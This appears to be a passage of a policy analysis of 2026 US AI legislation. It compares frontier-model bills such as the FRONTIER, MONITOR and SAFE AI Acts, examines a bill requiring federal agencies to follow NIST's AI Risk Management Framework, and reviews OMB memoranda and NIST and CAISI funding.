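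The administration finished its voluntary testing rules in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies that had seen the rules were large ones, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. The review bill would mostly avoid this problem because its office would have to issue regulations, which agencies normally publish for comment.

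In December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. They also promised minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January 2027. The promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

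### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with five co-sponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license auditors instead of models. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed auditor to report at least every six months on whether their safety practices were adequate. A developer would publish a safety report when it released a model but would not have to wait for approval.

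The Secretary of Commerce could, however, issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover a released model or one that a company was still developing or using only internally. The review bill does not include this emergency power or the July text's exemption for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model.

The bills also differ in how much risk they tolerate. Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under the review bill, the only test is whether the company has sufficiently reduced the risk, so a model's medical or economic value would not formally count in its favour. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the review bill has an official with almost the same title, but that alone does not show that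 Obernolte drew on the earlier text.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

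By 4 December there were three serious proposals on frontier AI, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined it.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require approval before release, as Moran's 2024 framework did.
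- The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as public use. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The review bill is not on that list and is not known to have been reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues described the SAFE AI Act as the only bipartisan bill of the three, so neither Moran nor any other Republican senator had joined Schiff's bill. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

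## Standards for federal agencies' own AI, and the money for NIST

The agency bill would require federal agencies that buy or build AI to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is otherwise voluntary. It does not address the release of frontier models.

### How the AI RMF works

The AI RMF divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST breaks these into 72 short statements of what an organisation should achieve, and a separate playbook suggests ways to achieve them.

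Suppose a benefits agency wants a tool that reads disability claims and sorts them into a fast queue and a slow one for closer checks. To govern the tool, the agency names an official who is responsible for it and can switch it off, and writes rules for reporting errors. To map the risks, staff work out who depends on the tool and how a mistake would affect them. A claim in the wrong queue might leave a disabled applicant without income for months. Staff might also notice that the vendor trained the tool on typed claims, although many older applicants write by hand.

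Measuring means testing for the problems staff have mapped. Staff might run the tool on old claims with known outcomes and find that it wrongly sends 4% of typed claims and 12% of handwritten ones to the slow queue. Managing means deciding what to do about those errors. The agency could have staff sort handwritten claims until the vendor improves the tool, or it could drop the tool.

Another agency could see the same 12% and change nothing. Both agencies might have followed the AI RMF, because NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

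The AI RMF may also change. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It is unclear how far NIST has got with that revision.

### What the agency bill would require

The bill's text, U.S. Congress' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* (2023), would give NIST a year from enactment to write guidance on using the AI RMF in government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding guidance to agencies, would then have 180 days to order agencies to follow it. The council that writes federal purchasing rules would have another year to add requirements for AI. If the bill had become law on the day Moran introduced it, OMB's order would have been due by May 2025 and the purchasing rules by May 2026.

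NIST's guidance would cover cybersecurity and staff training. It would also set minimum requirements for "profiles", which are versions of the AI RMF adapted to a particular use, such as sorting benefit claims. These could turn a general guide into specific duties. Every agency head would have to align the agency's AI policies with the AI RMF and OMB's order.

Before selling AI to an agency, a company would have to attest that it met NIST's standards. Model contract language would also require vendors to give "appropriate access to data, models, and parameters" for testing. Parameters include a model's weights, which companies often guard closely. NIST's director would define the terms of this access, so its extent would depend largely on how far NIST was willing to push vendors. With good access, the benefits agency could test the sorting tool on handwritten claims itself instead of relying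 on the vendor's figures.

The bill would also require OMB to address the government's shortage of experts. Within 180 days of enactment, OMB would set up an initiative to hire specialists and lend their expertise to agencies that asked for it. It would have to consult the United States Digital Service, a White House technology team that President Trump turned into the US DOGE Service in January 2025. The bill authorises no money for this initiative or any of the other duties it creates.

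NIST would have 90 days to study existing and planned standards for testing the AI that agencies buy, and another 90 to bring together the people who would develop new ones. Within a further year, it would have to produce testing methods and start to "monitor and review all" testing of AI that agencies acquire. NIST would need many more staff to do this, because agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in their 2024 inventories, although they built some of those systems themselves.

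Two of the reporting deadlines make little sense. Within a year of enactment, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would have to study the effects of applying the AI RMF, and OMB would have to issue its first report on how well agencies were following it. NIST might still be writing its guidance then, and OMB's order might be six months away. OMB would report again at least every three years, but the bill requires only one study from the Comptroller General.

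The bill exempts national security systems, which include intelligence and weapons systems, from the main duties. But the exemption applies only to one subsection, and the purchasing rules are in another. Read literally, the bill could still apply those rules to AI that the military buys for exempt systems.

### Who could enforce it

The bill sets no penalty for an agency that ignores it and gives the public no right to sue. OMB could put pressure on a slow agency through the budget process, and Congress could summon the agency's head to a hearing. An applicant who lost benefits might argue in court that the agency had broken the law, but would have to tie the loss to a specific duty. That would be difficult if the duty was only to "incorporate" a guide.

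A vendor that knowingly gave a false attestation to win a contract could be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. A rival bidder could also challenge a contract if the winner had not made the required attestation.

### The case for and against a legal duty

Moran's point that companies already use the AI RMF has some support. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations cited its "widespread adoption" in an April letter to House appropriators, though they gave no figures. Adoption suggests the guide is practical but does not show that it prevents harm. Companies that adopt it voluntarily can also ignore the parts they find inconvenient.

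Microsoft, Okta and Workday, which all sell software to the government, backed the bill in the announcement from Senator Jerry Moran's office. Workday's Chandler Morse said the government's buying power would send a message to the private sector. Companies that already follow the AI RMF also have a commercial reason to support the bill, since competitors would have to adopt the framework before they could sell to agencies. The bill's profiles for small businesses might reduce that advantage.

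Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the stronger case for the bill when he pointed out that agencies make important decisions with AI but often lack the expertise to evaluate what they are buying. *Cybersecurity Score* (2024), from the free-market think tank R Street, rated the bill "cyber positive" because it could improve the safety and security of the government's AI.

The main objection is that the AI RMF is too flexible to work well as a legal duty. NIST wrote it to suit organisations of every kind, so it sets no minimum standard for compliance. An agency could hold the meetings and file the documents without making its systems any safer, and an inspector would struggle to prove a violation. A vendor's attestation would be just as weak if it confirmed only that the company had a process for considering risk.

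There is a precedent for making agencies use a voluntary NIST guide. In May 2017 Trump ordered them to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, written for operators of critical infrastructure such as power companies. But another law already required agencies to meet detailed NIST security standards, so their security did not depend on the flexible guide alone. The agency bill would probably succeed only if NIST wrote similarly precise minimum requirements for AI. Precise rules are easier to enforce, but they can require the same steps for a chatbot that answers questions about park opening hours as for a tool that affects disability payments.

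### What OMB already requires

OMB already has rules on much of what the bill covers. It issued rules for agencies' AI in March 2024 under Biden and replaced them in April 2025 under Trump with two memoranda, M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing.

M-25-21 focuses on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, keep appropriate human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet these requirements, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The agency bill has no such rule, so the current policy is stricter on this point.

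M-25-22 directs agencies to write contracts that protect government data and make it easier to change vendors. A vendor may not train publicly available AI on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, which requires agencies to hold the large language models they buy to the administration's principles on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

The bill would still add a good deal:

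- It would cover more systems. An agency could argue that the benefits tool is not high-impact, because it only sorts claims and staff make the decisions. The bill would apply to the tool anyway.
- Vendors would have to attest to a common NIST standard. M-25-22 leaves agencies to negotiate much of what they get from vendors contract by contract.
- Congress would receive regular reports on whether agencies were following the AI RMF, as well as the Comptroller General's study.

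The bill would also last longer than a memorandum. The AI in Government Act of 2020 already requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' AI, but it gives OMB broad freedom over the content, so the Trump administration could replace Biden's rules within three months of taking office. The agency bill would require OMB to start from the AI RMF.

That protection is limited because the bill adopts the 2023 version "or any successor document". NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so a president who disliked the AI RMF could have the department rewrite it, and agencies would then have to follow the new version.

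### The bill's course since 2023

The Senate sent the agency bill to its Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 6936, in January 2024, and the House sent it to two committees. Both bills lapsed a year later.

Lieu introduced a new version, H.R. 8819, on 14 May 2026 with Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. Its stated purpose matches that of Moran's bill word for word, and it went to the House Science Committee (U.S. Congress, *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*, 2026). House bills list only House sponsors, so the record does not show whether Moran supports the new version.

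Lieu also has a broader bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, with Jay Obernolte. PYMNTS reported that one of its six priorities is to modernise how agencies adopt AI and manage its risks.

### NIST's budget and Moran's part in it

The agency bill concerns ordinary risks in the government's own use of AI, such as a wrongly delayed benefit claim or a leak of personal data. NIST's main work on extreme risks takes place in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Moran's subcommittee drafts the Senate's version of NIST's budget, which gives him more direct influence over this work than any of his AI bills has.

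The House passed the law that funds NIST for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) by 397 votes to 28, and the Senate passed it by 82 to 15. Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). In a statement on Capitol Releases, Moran welcomed the law's support for law enforcement, NASA's Artemis programme, scientific research and economic competitiveness.

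NIST received $1.85 billion, about 60% more than the year before. Nearly all of the increase went to earmarks, which are funds that members of Congress direct to particular projects, in this case outside NIST. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026).

| | 2025 law | 2026 law | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
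| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
| Total without earmarks | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |
| NIST laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |

Excluding earmarks, NIST's budget rose by about 2% in 2026, but the money for its laboratories fell slightly. The president's proposal would have given NIST less, cutting research and standards work by $150 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

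In a statement accompanying the law, Congress said it wanted NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and up to $10 million of its AI money on CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Because CAISI's figure is a maximum, not a minimum, Congress protected NIST's testing of advanced models less firmly than its general AI research.

Gates and Szakal put CAISI's budget slightly higher, at $11 million. That is about 0.6% of NIST's total budget and just over a fifth of the $50 million the review bill would authorise for its new office. CAISI could not take on that office's work without far more money.

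For fiscal 2027, Trump asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by 28%, not counting earmarks, and end a $175 million programme that helps manufacturers. But he also asked it to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million, more than Congress had provided the year before. The centre would use the money partly to test commercial AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and to analyse China's most advanced models.

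The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 12 November. The draft names Moran as the senator who will report it to the full Senate. According to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the bill would give NIST $1.1 billion. The summary does not give CAISI's share. The total is more than the president requested but less than NIST received in 2026, even excluding earmarks.

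The same draft would raise the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control agency, from $235 million to $414 million. That increase is more than six times what Trump requested for CAISI. Export controls can keep advanced technology away from adversaries, but they do little to show whether an American model is dangerous.

CAISI also lacks a firm legal basis because no statute establishes it. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill became law, CAISI would depend on Moran's subcommittee and its House counterpart for money each year. Congress has not settled the 2027 figures, and the government's temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for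 Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.
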